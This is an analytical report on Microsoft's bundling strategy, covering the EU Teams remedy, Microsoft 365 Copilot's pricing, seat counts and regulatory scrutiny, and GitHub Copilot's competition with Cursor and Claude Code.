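The Commission accepted Microsoft's commitments in September 2025, after rivals and customers commented and Microsoft widened some of the price gaps between suites with and without Teams by 50%. The terms appear in the European Commission's *Commission accepts commitments offered by Microsoft to address competition concerns*. Microsoft must sell European customers its suites without Teams at a lower price, and it may not offer bigger percentage discounts on the versions with Teams. Customers with long contracts get regular chances to switch to suites without Teams. Microsoft must also let competing chat products work with its applications and embed the web versions of Word, Excel and PowerPoint, and let customers take their Teams messages elsewhere.

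The pricing terms last seven years and the terms on interoperability and data last ten. A trustee monitors them, and disputes that it cannot settle go to fast-track arbitration. If Microsoft breaks the commitments, the Commission can fine it up to 10% of its worldwide annual turnover without having to prove an infringement. An early Slack employee describes the outcome as a win in an antitrust suit, but the Commission did not find that Microsoft broke the law, and Slack withdrew its complaint.

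Microsoft notified its sales partners of the minimum price gaps and applied them worldwide from November 2025. The table repeats, with these gaps, the example of the firm that would gain €4 of value from an €8 chat tool.

| Suite | Saving per person per month without Teams | Net cost of the €8 chat tool | What the firm does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 and Office 365 E3 and E5 | €8.00 | €0 | Switches and gains €4 |
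| Microsoft 365 Business Standard and Premium, Office 365 E1 | €3.00 | €5.00 | Keeps Teams |
| Microsoft 365 Business Basic | €1.50 | €6.50 | Keeps Teams |

So the remedy makes a large difference to big companies on the expensive plans and much less to small ones. Even a big company may not switch. UC Today's *What Did Microsoft’s Teams Unbundling Really Achieve for the UCaaS Market?* argues that extra administration, weaker integration and the price of alternatives can cancel out the saving. Microsoft was still clarifying the terms in December 2026, when it confirmed that future suites with comparable features would also need a cheaper version without Teams, according to WinFuture's *Druck der EU* (2026).

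### Separating the bundle from the pandemic and from quality

Teams had already overtaken Slack in 2019, before the pandemic, but the pandemic explains much of the later gap. Teams gained 19 million daily users in the eight months before early March 2020 and 43 million in the next two months, when firms needed video meetings. Teams offered both video meetings and chat, Slack's main product, so many of the new users were not choosing it over Slack for chat.

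Evidence about quality differs between the buyers and users of the software. MSPoweruser's *Latest research shows Microsoft Teams is stomping Slack* reports that chief information officers, who buy the software, told the research firm ETR that Teams was gaining among the largest companies while Slack's share was mostly flat. But Productiv, which tracks how companies use their software subscriptions, found 175,000 people using Slack and 70,000 using Teams, with many using both. TechRadar's *Workers are actually far more obsessed with Slack than Microsoft Teams* reports that these workers preferred Slack for chat and Teams for video calls. Productiv's clients may buy more specialist software than most firms, so the totals are weak evidence about the whole market. Still, the difference between buyers and users is consistent with administrators choosing the software.

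Creative Strategies' *Best Product Beats Best Bundle* used a survey to question the belief that bundling had made Teams the default. Slack's later performance may also have another cause. Rodgers writes that after the sale, Salesforce's sales staff barely used Slack, did not understand it and had little incentive to sell it.

Microsoft put Teams into its suites from the start, so there is no comparable group of Office customers who were never offered it. The closest empirical study covers the 1990s, when Microsoft and Lotus competed to sell spreadsheets and word processors. Gandal, Markovich and Riordan (2012), in *Ain't it "Suite"?*, estimated what buyers wanted from those products and then simulated markets with and without suites. They found that buyers who valued one program highly tended to value the other highly too, and that buyers placed some extra value on getting both together.

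Both findings help to explain Teams. A seller with only one product has to compete for its best customers where the suite is already strong, and the suite gains from integration as well as price. But the study also found that buyers preferred Microsoft's individual products. *Ain’t it 'Suite'?*, the authors' summary on VoxEU, says Microsoft was well placed because it already had highly rated programs. The 1990s result therefore cannot show how much a bundle can help a weaker product, which is the harder question about Teams.

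The 2023 unbundling is a poor natural experiment for measuring how much the bundle helped Teams. ITPro's *Slack won the battle over Microsoft Teams unbundling* reported that the number of people using Teams on their phones stayed at about 19 million afterwards. By then companies had years of messages and habits in Teams, so the result measures how hard it is to leave and cannot show whether they would have chosen Teams in 2017 if they had had to pay for it. The bundle very probably sped up Teams' growth and limited Slack's, but the size of the effect is unknown.

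### What would have to be true of AI tools

The condition AI meets least well is near-zero cost per extra user, because an AI assistant uses computing power every time it answers. If serving one person cost €5 a month, giving the assistant to 85 million people, the number on Office 365 in 2016, would cost €5.1 billion a year. Microsoft charges separately for its full Copilot assistant. Cheaper models would bring AI's cost per user closer to that of chat, unless people used them far more as a result.

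The bundled tool would also have to be nearly as good as its rivals. In the example above, the firm rejects a chat tool that is worth €4 more than the bundled one because it costs €8. But a coding tool that saves a programmer several hours a month is worth far more than its subscription price, which may be why Anthropic has kept gaining business customers despite the office bundles.

Microsoft also had a stable product to copy in Slack. This fits Teece's point that distribution matters most once buyers have settled on what they want. AI tools still change with each new model, so a copy can be out of date by the time administrators switch it on. Startups could lose this advantage if the tools start changing more slowly.

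For Microsoft's success with Teams to be repeated in AI applications, administrators would need to keep control of which product their company uses. They have less control over AI applications, which individual users more often start buying themselves. But this gives startups little protection, because Slack also spread through individual teams and Teams still passed it.

The advantage that AI tools share most closely with Teams is control over log-ins, email and files, since an assistant is more useful if it can read a company's documents. Regulators are paying attention to this control earlier than they did with Teams. *Proposed decision* (2026), from Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), would give Microsoft's business software "strategic market status", which allows closer regulation. The CMA named bundling, default settings and limits on interoperability as concerns when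 it opened the investigation, and *Microsoft faces tougher UK oversight under CMA proposal* (Ingham, 2026) reports that it is also looking at rivals to Copilot. Its final decision is due by 13 February 2027.

Slack waited more than five years for a remedy. In June 2026 the European Commission used emergency measures to make Meta open WhatsApp to rival AI agents. The Commission's competition chief, Teresa Ribera, said that "competition can be lost long before a final decision is adopted", as The Irish Times' *EU orders Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI agents* (2026) reported.

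## Microsoft 365 Copilot: selling AI to an installed base

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant that Microsoft sells to its installed base, the companies already paying for its office software. *Microsoft Cloud Powers FY27 Q1 Results* (Redmond, 2026) reports that these companies have 470 million paid seats. Microsoft gave the same customers Teams at no extra charge and overtook Slack, but it charges for the full version of Copilot, so companies have to decide whether each seat is worth the money. In July 2026, almost three years after the launch, about one seat in 16 had the full version.

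### What Copilot does and what it costs

Copilot works inside Word, Excel, PowerPoint, Outlook and Teams, and in its own chat window. A user can ask it to draft a document, summarise a meeting or find out who agreed to a deadline. To answer, it searches the emails, files, calendars and chats that the user has permission to open, and passes the relevant passages to a language model along with the request. Companies pay mainly for this access to work data. Many business subscribers already have Copilot Chat, a free assistant that answers mostly from the web.

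In June 2026 Microsoft released Cowork, which lets Copilot carry out multi-step tasks. It also introduced Autopilots, agents that work for long periods without supervision. By October it had combined chat, Cowork, Autopilots and coding in one application for companies and consumers.

The main price changes since 2023 are below. All figures are US list prices per person per month, and large customers often negotiate discounts.

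| Date | Change | Price |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Copilot goes on sale to large companies, with a minimum of 300 seats | $30 on top of the office suite |
| January 2024 | Microsoft drops the minimum | $30 |
| January 2025 | Consumer subscriptions to Microsoft 365 gain Copilot | $3 more for the subscription |
| December 2025 | Copilot Business goes on sale to firms with up to 300 seats | $21 on top of the office suite |
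| May 2026 | The E7 suite, which includes Copilot, goes on sale | $99 for the whole suite |
| July 2026 | Microsoft starts charging for heavier use of Cowork | Credits, on top of the seat |
| December 2026 | Usage charges become the default for Copilot Business | Up to 4,000 credits, unless the customer changes the limit |

Credits are a form of usage-based billing, in which customers pay for the amount of AI work done. When Microsoft introduced credits in 2025, each cost one cent. At that rate, the default limit for Copilot Business is $40 a month, nearly twice the price of the licence. Millward (2026), in CRN's *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*, reports that resellers of Microsoft's software can set the limit to zero for their customers.

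Nadella told investors in October that IT departments usually pay for the seats, while other departments pay for the work that agents do. Usage charges therefore give Microsoft a second budget to draw on. They also shift to customers some of the risk that a few heavy users cost more to serve than their seats bring in. The number of customers paying for credits grew by more than 75% in the third quarter, but Hood expects office customers to adopt usage pricing more slowly than programmers did.

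E7 puts Copilot in a package with three other products. E5 is a suite of office and security software, Entra controls who can log in to what, and Agent 365 lets administrators register and supervise a company's AI agents. At list prices in July 2026, E7 cost $99, compared with $117 for the four products bought separately (E5 at $60, Copilot at $30, Agent 365 at $15 and the Entra package at $12).

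A company that wanted the other three products would pay $87 for them, so Copilot adds only $12 to its bill. A rival assistant priced at $30 would have to be worth $18 a month more to that company than Copilot. Slack faced a harsher version of this problem with Teams, because Office customers at first saved nothing by declining Teams, whereas a company that does not want Copilot can still buy E5 and save $39.

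### Paid seats since January 2026

Microsoft first published a seat count on 28 January 2026, more than two years after Copilot went on sale. Foley (2026) reports in *Microsoft Claims 15 Million Paid M365 Copilot Seats* that the figure excludes consumer subscriptions and people who use only the free Copilot Chat.

| Microsoft's results call | Paid Copilot seats | Paid Microsoft 365 business seats | Share with Copilot |
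|---|---|---|---|
| 28 January 2026 | 15 million | 450 million | 3.3% |
| 29 April 2026 | About 20 million at most (calculated) | 450–470 million | Under 4.5% |
| 29 July 2026 | Over 30 million | 450–470 million | 6.4–6.7% |
| 28 October 2026 | No new figure | 470 million | At least 6.4%, if few customers cancelled |

The April figure follows from two statements that Microsoft made in July. Copilot had passed 30 million paid seats, and Microsoft had added more than twice as many seats in the second quarter as in the first. So at most about 5 million of the roughly 15 million seats added since January came in the first quarter, and at least 10 million came in the second.

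E7 went on sale during that second quarter, and by the end of July hundreds of companies had bought "millions of seats". The accounting firm EY bought 400,000. Since E7 includes Copilot, some of the acceleration probably came from companies buying the package, but "millions" is too vague to estimate how much.

The customers Nadella named account for only a small part of the growth. NHS England (505,000 seats), EY, KPMG (276,000), HSBC (200,000) and ten companies with at least 60,000 seats each add up to about 2 million seats, some of which were part of rollouts still under way.

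In October Microsoft gave growth rates for Copilot but no seat count. According to the *Q1 FY2027 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), daily users rose by nearly 50% in a quarter and more than fivefold in a year. The number of seats can't be worked out from these rates, because daily users can increase without new sales. For example, if 20% of 30 million seat holders used Copilot on a given day in June and 30% did in September, daily users would rise by half, from 6 million to 9 million. Nadella also did not say whether the daily users included people on the free version.

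The number of customers with more than 50,000 seats rose more than eightfold over the year, but Microsoft has not said how many there were at the start. Volkswagen's plan to give Copilot to 330,000 employees is large for one company but equals about 1% of the July seat total. If Microsoft had added another 10 million seats in the third quarter, it would have had about 40 million, or 8.5% of the installed base. The October figures are consistent with that total but also with a much lower one.

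Hood said sales of the cheaper E3 suite and of products sold on their own fell short of Microsoft's plans, and that the company was still working out how to sell them alongside E7, Copilot and usage charges. The number of paid Microsoft 365 business seats still grew 5%, mostly among smaller firms and frontline workers such as shop and hospital staff.

### Copilot revenue and capital spending

If 1 percent of the 470 million seats, or 4.7 million, had Copilot at $30 a month, Microsoft would collect about $1.7 billion a year. If every seat had it at that price, Microsoft would collect $169 billion, just under the $170 billion it expects to spend on capital projects in 2026.

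The revenue from the 30 million seats that existed in July depends heavily on the average price. Besides the two list prices, the table includes $12, the amount Copilot adds to the cost of E7 for a company that wants everything else in the package.

| Average price per month | Each 1% of 470 million seats | 30 million seats | Share of 2026 capital spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 | $1.7bn a year | $10.8bn a year | 6.4% |
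| $21 | $1.2bn | $7.6bn | 4.4% |
| $12 | $0.7bn | $4.3bn | 2.5% |

Microsoft does not publish Copilot's revenue, but we can estimate a rough upper limit on how much the product has added from the company's accounts. In the third quarter, revenue from Microsoft 365's business customers grew 18% on an adjusted basis, according to Microsoft's *FY27 Q1*, while the number of seats grew 5%. Microsoft's cloud revenue was $63.9 billion, of which $33.2 billion came from Azure. Even if Microsoft 365 had earned all of the remaining $30.7 billion, revenue growth beyond what the new seats explain would be about $3.4 billion a quarter, or $13.5 billion a year. That figure also includes growth from E5, E7, GitHub Copilot and ordinary price rises.

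The earlier estimate for $200 billion of capital spending implies that Microsoft needs about $35 billion of revenue a year to support its $170 billion if servers last six years, and $44 billion if they last four. Copilot revenue at full list price would cover 31% of the lower figure. To cover all of it, Microsoft would need 97 million paid seats, about a fifth of its installed base. The true requirement is somewhat higher because Microsoft buys more short-lived equipment than the estimate assumed.

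Most of Microsoft's new capacity serves other products and customers, so Copilot does not have to cover the whole cost. Azure's revenue in the third quarter was $10.8 billion higher than a year earlier, which is as much as 30 million Copilot seats would bring in over a full year at list price. For now, renting out computers pays for far more of the data centres than selling assistants does.

### What trials found and which assistants workers choose

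The largest published time savings come from Microsoft. In July Nadella said staff in an NHS England trial had saved an average of 43 minutes a day. He did not say how the trial measured the saving or whether it had a comparison group. Companies also tend to choose their best results to present to investors.

British officials ran two trials in the last three months of 2024. The Government Digital Service gave Copilot to 20,000 civil servants, who reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. The Department for Business and Trade handed out 1,000 licences and also observed staff doing set tasks. Copilot users summarised reports faster and better than colleagues without it. They analysed data in Excel more slowly and less accurately, and made PowerPoint slides about seven minutes faster but of lower quality. The department found no robust evidence that the time saved had raised productivity,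 though it had collected little data on this. Its staff used Copilot only about 1.1 times per working day.

Australia's Digital Transformation Agency ran a Copilot trial with about 7,600 government staff in the first half of 2024, and only a third used it every day. In all three government trials, many participants had volunteered or wanted the tool, which would tend to raise use and satisfaction.

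*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025), by Dillon, Jaffe, Immorlica and Stanton, studied 7,137 workers at 66 firms, some of whom received Copilot by lottery. In the second half of the six-month experiment, the 80% of recipients who used Copilot spent two hours less on email each week and worked less outside normal hours. The researchers found no change in the number or kinds of tasks that people did. Several of the researchers worked for Microsoft, but the random assignment makes the result hard to skew.

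Saving two hours a week adds up to nearly nine hours a month, so a seat at $30 a month costs about $3.50 for each hour saved. The British figure of 26 minutes a day gives a similar price. At that price Copilot is a bargain, and a company that turns it down must doubt either that the savings are real or that staff will use the spare time for useful work. The evidence better supports the doubt about how staff will use the time.

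Workers who can choose their AI tools often prefer others to Copilot. Bloomberg reported in June 2025 that the drug company Amgen had planned to buy Copilot for 20,000 employees and that many of them were using ChatGPT a year later. Amgen said staff found ChatGPT useful for research and for summarising scientific papers, while Copilot was still useful inside Outlook and Teams. In surveys of Americans who pay for AI tools by the research firm Recon Analytics, the share naming Copilot as their main tool fell from 18.8% in July 2025 to 11.5% in January 2026.

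Buyers and users were divided in much the same way over Teams and Slack. All this evidence dates from before Cowork and the other changes of 2026. It helps explain Copilot's slow start but is of little use for comparing today's version with ChatGPT or Claude.

### Why companies bought slowly and what changed in 2026

When Copilot went on sale, a company on the E3 suite was paying $36 per person a month, so adding Copilot raised its bill by 83%. For a firm with 10,000 employees, Copilot would add $3.6 million a year, and its benefits would be hard to measure. Price clearly put off some buyers, and Microsoft acknowledged this by offering smaller firms a version at $21. But price cannot be the whole explanation, because companies were paying for ChatGPT and Claude during the same years.

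Quality was a second problem. Microsoft said in July that satisfaction scores had doubled in three quarters, which implies that early users were not very happy. It had also cut the delay before Copilot responds by 25% in one quarter.

The third difficulty comes from Copilot's main attraction, which is that it can find anything the user has permission to open. In many companies those permissions are far too loose. A salary spreadsheet shared with the whole firm may go unnoticed for years, but with Copilot an employee can find it by asking what colleagues earn. Careful companies therefore have to clean up years of file permissions before they switch the assistant on for everyone. A startup's chat assistant with no access to company files does not require this.

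Finally, Copilot was expensive to serve, and a flat fee discouraged Microsoft from sending every question to the best and most costly model. This constraint has loosened considerably. Microsoft said in July that the same equipment could handle four times as much Copilot work as at the start of the year, and in October it reported a further gain of more than 50% in a quarter. If both figures measure the same thing, capacity rose about sixfold. The cost of answering a simple question should therefore have fallen steeply, but the cost of serving a seat may not have, because Cowork and Autopilots use much more computing power per request.

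Microsoft no longer relies on one company's models for Copilot. It started with OpenAI's, began adding Anthropic's Claude models in September 2025, and now also uses its own MAI models. In October Nadella said that 90% of Copilot questions went through an automatic mode, which chooses a model for each task by weighing quality, speed and cost. That mode can send a request to tidy a table to a small, cheap model and a difficult analysis to an expensive one.

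Microsoft says one of its own small models does the most common Excel tasks about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 at a much lower cost. Nadella wants Microsoft's models to match the leading models within three to six months of the leading models' release. If that works, most daily office questions would not need a frontier model, and Microsoft would keep more of each $30 subscription. It would still have to buy models for hard tasks from OpenAI and Anthropic, whose assistants compete with Copilot.

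Nadella also presents the choice of models as protection for customers. Millward (2026), in *Microsoft CEO Nadella Touts AI Model Choice, Resilience*, quotes him saying that "every model is substitutable", because Copilot keeps a company's data and the record of its work outside any single model. A customer can then switch models without losing either. Leaving Copilot is harder because Microsoft holds both, which suits a company whose strength lies in its installed base.

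Better models, agents that finish whole tasks and the discount inside E7 all arrived within about a year, so it is not possible to say how much each contributed to the growth of 2026. Microsoft's figures on use suggest that the discount was not the only cause. Conversations per user nearly doubled in the year to July. Large customers now take days instead of months to get more than 80% of their seat holders using Copilot at least once a month, though that is a low standard for a tool that costs $360 a year.

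### Competition inquiries

Britain's inquiry is the most advanced. The CMA's proposal to give Microsoft "strategic market status" covers office suites, PC and server operating systems, security software and databases, according to *UK regulator proposes new oversight of Microsoft business software* (Salvador, 2026). The status would let the regulator write rules for Microsoft, though each rule would need a separate process. It is not a finding that Microsoft broke the law.

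Ingham reports that the CMA attributes Microsoft's strength to the difficulty of switching suppliers. The CMA will examine whether customers pass over other products because their Microsoft package already includes similar features, and whether other AI companies have a "level playing field" against Copilot. AI assistants need to read a company's email and files, so any rules on connecting rival products to Microsoft's software could matter more than price.

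Microsoft disputes the proposal. Its spokesperson told reporters that its products, "including Copilot, are open and interoperable", and that customers could use them alongside competing services. When the inquiry opened in May, the company promised to work "quickly and constructively" with the regulator, according to TechRadar's *UK opens antitrust enquiry into Microsoft dominance of business software*.

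Outside opinion on Copilot is divided. ITIF, a Washington think tank, argues in *Comments to CMA Regarding Its Strategic Market Status Investigation* (2026) that Microsoft has no substantial market power in AI assistants, because Copilot competes with Gemini, ChatGPT, Claude and others. An AI company supported the investigation in a submission published as *Anonymous provider of AI services* (2026), pointing to the many Microsoft licences that include Copilot Chat for free.

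ITIF is right that Copilot does not dominate the market today, since 6% of the installed base pays for it and many workers choose ChatGPT instead. But the CMA is asking whether Microsoft's power in office software could carry over into AI, and Copilot's current share does not answer that question. Teams also had few users in its first year. The free Copilot Chat is a closer parallel to Teams than the $30 product is.

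The CMA has hired Jigsaw Research to interview customers about how they buy business software and whether they could realistically switch, according to the CMA's *Microsoft's business software ecosystem* (2026). On 2 December it published the responses to its proposal. It will consider them before its final decision in February.

*UK regulator probes whether Microsoft misled 365 customers over Copilot price rises* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Britain's CMA is separately investigating whether Microsoft obscured a cheaper "Classic" plan without Copilot when it added the assistant to consumer subscriptions and raised the price. Australia's consumer regulator had sued Microsoft over similar conduct in October 2025. The price rise helped consumer subscription revenue grow 24% in the second quarter of 2026. Growth slowed to 17% in the third quarter as the increase began to drop out of the yearly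 comparison.

Microsoft's 2025 settlement with the European Commission covers Teams and does not require the company to sell a cheaper suite without Copilot. In the United States, Bloomberg reported in February 2026 that the Federal Trade Commission had sent Microsoft's rivals formal demands for information. The agency asked how Microsoft combines AI, security and identity software with Windows and Office. Microsoft combined the same kinds of products to create E7.

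## GitHub Copilot and the market for AI coding tools

Microsoft released GitHub Copilot, the first widely used AI coding tool, in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. Here "Copilot" means the coding tool, which is separate from Microsoft 365 Copilot. By the middle of 2026, almost twice as many professional developers were using Anthropic's Claude Code as Copilot. Microsoft lost first place in coding tools despite its early lead and its distribution, whereas in office assistants it had trailed from the start.

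### Microsoft's head start

Microsoft bought GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, for $7.5 billion in 2018. It also makes Visual Studio Code (VS Code), a free code editor that millions of programmers use. In 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI and got early access to its models. GitHub previewed Copilot, which ran on an OpenAI model trained on public code, in June 2021, and a year later began selling it for $10 a month.

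Copilot was sold to GitHub's customers, appeared in VS Code and used an OpenAI model that few rivals could match. It had more than a million paying users by October 2023. Nadella said in July 2024 that it was already a bigger business than all of GitHub had been when Microsoft bought it. Some programmers sued over the use of their code, but they lost a copyright claim on appeal in September 2026.

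GitHub still brings Copilot many new users. According to heise's *GitHub*, more than 36 million people joined the site in the year to October 2025, and almost 80% of new users tried Copilot. GitHub has offered a free version of Copilot since December 2024, so the 80% figure is better evidence of the tool's reach than of users' willingness to pay.

VS Code was a weaker asset than it looked because Microsoft publishes most of its source code for anyone to reuse. Anysphere used that code to build Cursor, which it launched in 2023. A programmer could move from VS Code to Cursor in a few minutes and keep the same layout, shortcuts and most add-ons. Slack's customers could not bring their Office files and log-ins with them so easily.

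### From completing lines to finishing tasks

The first version of Copilot completed code as the programmer typed. The editor sent the model the text around the cursor and passages from other open files, and the model returned the next few lines, which appeared in grey. The programmer pressed a key to accept them or kept typing. Suggestions had to arrive in a fraction of a second, so a small, fast model suited the task. The company that controlled the editor could best see what the programmer was doing.

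An agent works in a loop. The programmer describes a task, such as fixing a bug, and the model replies with an action, such as searching the code for a function. The tool carries out the action and sends the result back. The model then edits a file, runs the tests, reads the errors and tries again until the tests pass. Agents can also create branches (separate working copies of the code), open pull requests (proposed changes that other people check before adding them to the project) and review code, according to *Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild* (Popescu, Gros and colleagues, 2026).

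Coding agents use far more computing power than code completion does. Suppose a completion sends the model 2,000 tokens, which are words or parts of words. An agent that takes 50 steps and rereads 50,000 tokens at each step sends 2.5 million, the same number as 1,250 completions. A flat $10 subscription that covers the cost of a month of completions can lose money on a few days of agent work.

Agents also made it less important to own the editor. Anthropic previewed Claude Code in February 2025 as a program for the terminal, the text window where programmers type commands. It reads and changes files on the programmer's computer, so it works with any editor or none. Copilot's users are also spread across editors. JetBrains, a Czech company that sells rival editors, found that 39% of Copilot users use it in a JetBrains product.

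Owning GitHub, where companies store their code, gives Microsoft only a little more control. Git, the open system GitHub is built on, puts a full copy of a project on each programmer's machine, and a coding agent can work on that copy without going through GitHub. GitHub also accepts pull requests from any tool. An office assistant, by contrast, needs Microsoft's permission to read email and files held in Microsoft's cloud.

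GitHub is still useful to Microsoft because customers store their finished code there. Nadella said in July that every major coding agent runs on the platform, and GitHub had 225 million users by then. But Microsoft earns little extra when a customer pays Anthropic for the agent and uses GitHub to store the result. Microsoft also has little to gain from blocking outside agents, because that would push customers towards other code hosts.

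### How large the three products are

The table gives the main company and press figures, but no measure covers all three products on the same basis. Annualised revenue is usually the latest month's revenue multiplied by 12, so for a fast-growing company it is higher than actual revenue over the past year.

| Product | Date | Figure | Source and type |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | July 2025 | 20 million users | Microsoft, counting everyone who had ever used it |
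| GitHub Copilot | January 2026 | 4.7 million paying subscribers | Microsoft, results call |
| GitHub Copilot | July 2026 | 50 million users | Microsoft, results call |
| Cursor | November 2025 | Over $1bn annualised revenue | Anysphere, funding announcement |
| Cursor | February 2026 | Over $2bn annualised revenue, over 1 million daily users | Press reports |
| Claude Code | November 2025 | $1bn annualised revenue | Anthropic, company announcement |
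| Claude Code | February 2026 | Over $2.5bn annualised revenue | Anthropic, funding announcement |

Copilot has by far the most users, but most of them don't pay. If 4.7 million people paid in January and 50 million had used it by July, about one in ten pays, perhaps somewhat more now that paid seats have grown. Anthropic includes Claude Code in its general subscriptions, so counting its subscribers would not separate programmers from everyone else.

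Microsoft does not publish Copilot's revenue, but its prices and subscriber count give a rough range. In January the individual plan cost $10 a month, the standard business plan $19 and the most expensive plans $39. Copilot's 4.7 million subscribers would bring in $0.6 billion a year if all were on the individual plan, $1.1 billion on the standard business plan and $2.2 billion on the most expensive plans. Cursor's $2 billion was probably larger, because Copilot could have matched it only if most subscribers were on the top plans.

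In July Microsoft said that Copilot revenue had "accelerated over 60%" on the previous quarter. If that means revenue rose by 60%, it would have gone from $1.1 billion a year to about $1.8 billion. The phrase could also mean that the growth rate rose, which would imply a much smaller increase in revenue.

Spending by companies has grown even faster. Rojas (2026), in *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year*, reports that two companies share 70% of the market and that one company's assistant has more than half. That is at least $17 billion for the leader and about $10 billion for everyone outside the top two. The survey and payment data suggest that Claude Code is the leader. Menlo Ventures put all business spending on AI applications at $19 billion in 2025. The two totals may not be strictly comparable, but the coding market is much larger than it was when Cursor passed Copilot.

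### What developers say they use

The largest survey, JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026), covered more than 15,000 professional developers from May to July. Of these, 90% used coding agents at work at least weekly and 68% did so daily. The January figures in the table come from an earlier JetBrains survey of more than 10,000 developers, so small changes could reflect differences between the samples.

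| Tool | Share of developers using it at work, earlier | May–July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 18% (January 2026) | 39% |
| GitHub Copilot | 29% (a year before) | 21% |
| OpenAI's Codex | 3% (January 2026) | 16% |
| Cursor | 18% (January 2026) | 12% |

Claude Code was also the main tool of 31% of developers, or nearly four in five of its users. In the United States, 47% of developers used it. Cursor's use fell most in China, from 28% to 16%. JetBrains sells its own AI tools and might gain from the impression that all Microsoft products are vulnerable to competitors, but its own assistant reached only 9%, and it weighted the results to correct for developers who already knew its products.

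Copilot came first in a smaller survey from the same spring. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026), which surveyed 1,100 developers and other professionals in late April, found that among those who preferred to work with a single agent, 65% chose Copilot and 50% chose Claude Code, with some evidently naming both. The two surveys differ by too much for chance to explain, since a sample of that size is usually accurate to within a few points. They more likely differ because they reached different people. The Stack Overflow figures leave out people who run several agents at once, who are probably the keenest users of the newer tools.

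Employers also affect which tools programmers use. COR Summit's *Claude Code overtakes Copilot* summarises a 2026 survey by The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter for software engineers. At small startups, 75% of respondents used Claude Code and 42% used Cursor, while 56% of respondents at companies with more than 10,000 employees used Copilot. Large companies already have contracts with GitHub, and their IT departments often prefer Microsoft's tools. So the installed base does protect Copilot, mostly where someone other than the programmer chooses the tool.

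### Counting the code that agents write

Agents often mark the work they submit, so outsiders can count it. Amplifying's *Agent Trends* (2026) tracks marked pull requests in public projects on GitHub. In a week of late October, it counted about 1.6 million from Claude Code, 334,000 from Codex, 128,000 from Cursor and 12,966 from Copilot's agent. Ten weeks earlier, it had counted 514,000 from Claude Code and 13,954 from Copilot, so Claude Code's count roughly tripled while Copilot's fell by 7%.

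The gap exaggerates Copilot's weakness. Amplifying's count for Copilot is exact, but it includes only requests that Copilot's agent opens under its own name. It misses work that programmers do with Copilot in an editor and then submit themselves. The Claude Code figure is an estimate based on labels that the tool adds to its work.

Amplifying's data also leaves out most agent work. The six agents it lists opened about 2.1 million marked pull requests that week, a rate of about 9 million a month. GitHub counted 110 million pull requests started by agents in September, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026), so Amplifying's data covers only about a twelfth of them. The rest are mainly in companies' private projects, where Copilot is likely to be stronger.

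According to GitHub, agents started 17% of pull requests in March and more than 40% in September. The number they started rose about sixfold, which implies that all pull requests grew from about 108 million a month to as many as 275 million. Agents therefore added to the work people were already submitting. Microsoft told investors in October that agents had opened more than a third of requests, according to AlphaSense's *Microsoft Corp Earnings*. That is lower than the September figure, perhaps because it covers the whole quarter.

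Independent counts are lower but are also rising. AI World's *AI agents are increasingly writing open source software code* (2026) found that, across a million important open-source projects, the share of requests naming an agent as co-author rose from 2% in October 2025 to 10% in May 2026. The share that maintainers rejected fell over the same period, so the added code was not obviously worse. *Agentic Much* (2026) estimated that 22% to 29% of 128,018 GitHub projects had adopted coding agents by February.

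### How Microsoft responded

Copilot relied on OpenAI's models alone until October 2024, when GitHub announced that programmers could also choose models from Anthropic and Google. Microsoft has since added its own. Nadella said in July that millions of developers had used MAI-Code-1-Flash, a small Microsoft model, in Copilot. They accepted more of its suggestions, and a typical request used 10% fewer tokens.

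In October 2026 GitHub launched Copilot Fusion, which automatically selects the model, or mix of models, for each step of a task. Constantin (2026), in *GitHub Universe*, reports a Microsoft executive's claim that the strongest version of Copilot Fusion came within two points of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 Max on an index of coding agents, at half the cost and in 40% less time. Nadella's figure of up to 77% lower cost is a best case, but an average saving close to half would still matter a great deal to a company that pays rivals for many of its models.

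GitHub also built its own agents and opened its platform to other companies' agents. Copilot gained an agent inside VS Code in February 2025 and another that works in GitHub's cloud in May. In October 2025 GitHub announced Agent HQ, which lets customers run agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Cognition on GitHub, according to Particle.news' *GitHub Octoverse*. A new Copilot app can run several agent sessions at once across different projects, and users can move a session between the app, the editor and the web.

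By offering Agent HQ, Microsoft accepts that many customers will prefer another company's agent, but it hopes they will still want one place to assign the work, review it and control what the agents are allowed to access. Particle.news calls this a "control plane", and it resembles Agent 365 in Microsoft's office business.

Microsoft introduced usage-based billing for Copilot in the second quarter of 2026. It says that the number of business seats kept growing and that customers spent significant amounts on top of their seats. CRN reports that customers' use of credits for GitHub's agent features more than doubled in the third quarter. Strong demand for GitHub Copilot helped business revenue from Microsoft 365 beat expectations.

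Since 28 October, companies on GitHub Enterprise have been able to use every Copilot feature without a separate subscription, paying only for the credits they use. This makes Copilot more like Teams, because programmers at a company that already pays for GitHub can try it without a new budget line or a decision about seats. Unlike Teams, though, Copilot adds to the bill with every task, so price still matters when programmers compare it with other tools.

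### Why the lead changed hands

Copilot lost ground twice, first to Cursor in 2024 and 2025 and then to Claude Code, and the causes appear to differ.

GitHub's slow product work best explains Cursor's rise. Many programmers preferred Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet for coding, and Cursor's users could choose it almost as soon as it was released in June 2024. GitHub didn't announce it for Copilot until October. Cursor also let programmers edit several files with one instruction that summer, and GitHub previewed its version in October. Menlo Ventures credits Cursor's success to the same two features. A few months is a short delay for a large company, but Cursor's early users were the ones who recommended tools to their colleagues, and its annualised revenue had reached about $100 million by January 2025.

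Speed explains Claude Code's success less well, because Microsoft lost the lead even though it was on time with agents. GitHub previewed its agent for VS Code on 6 February 2025, about two weeks before Anthropic previewed Claude Code. GitHub had also shown an experimental tool for planning and carrying out whole tasks in April 2024, so Microsoft had seen where the market was going.

Model quality alone cannot explain these changes in share either. Copilot and Cursor both sell access to Claude models, yet Copilot's share fell from 29% to 21% in a year when its customers could choose those models. Still, the two tools that gained in the JetBrains survey, Claude Code and Codex, belong to companies that make leading models, while the two that lost, Copilot and Cursor, depend heavily on other companies' models. A model maker can train its model and tool to work together, and its engineers can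 use a new model months before customers can.

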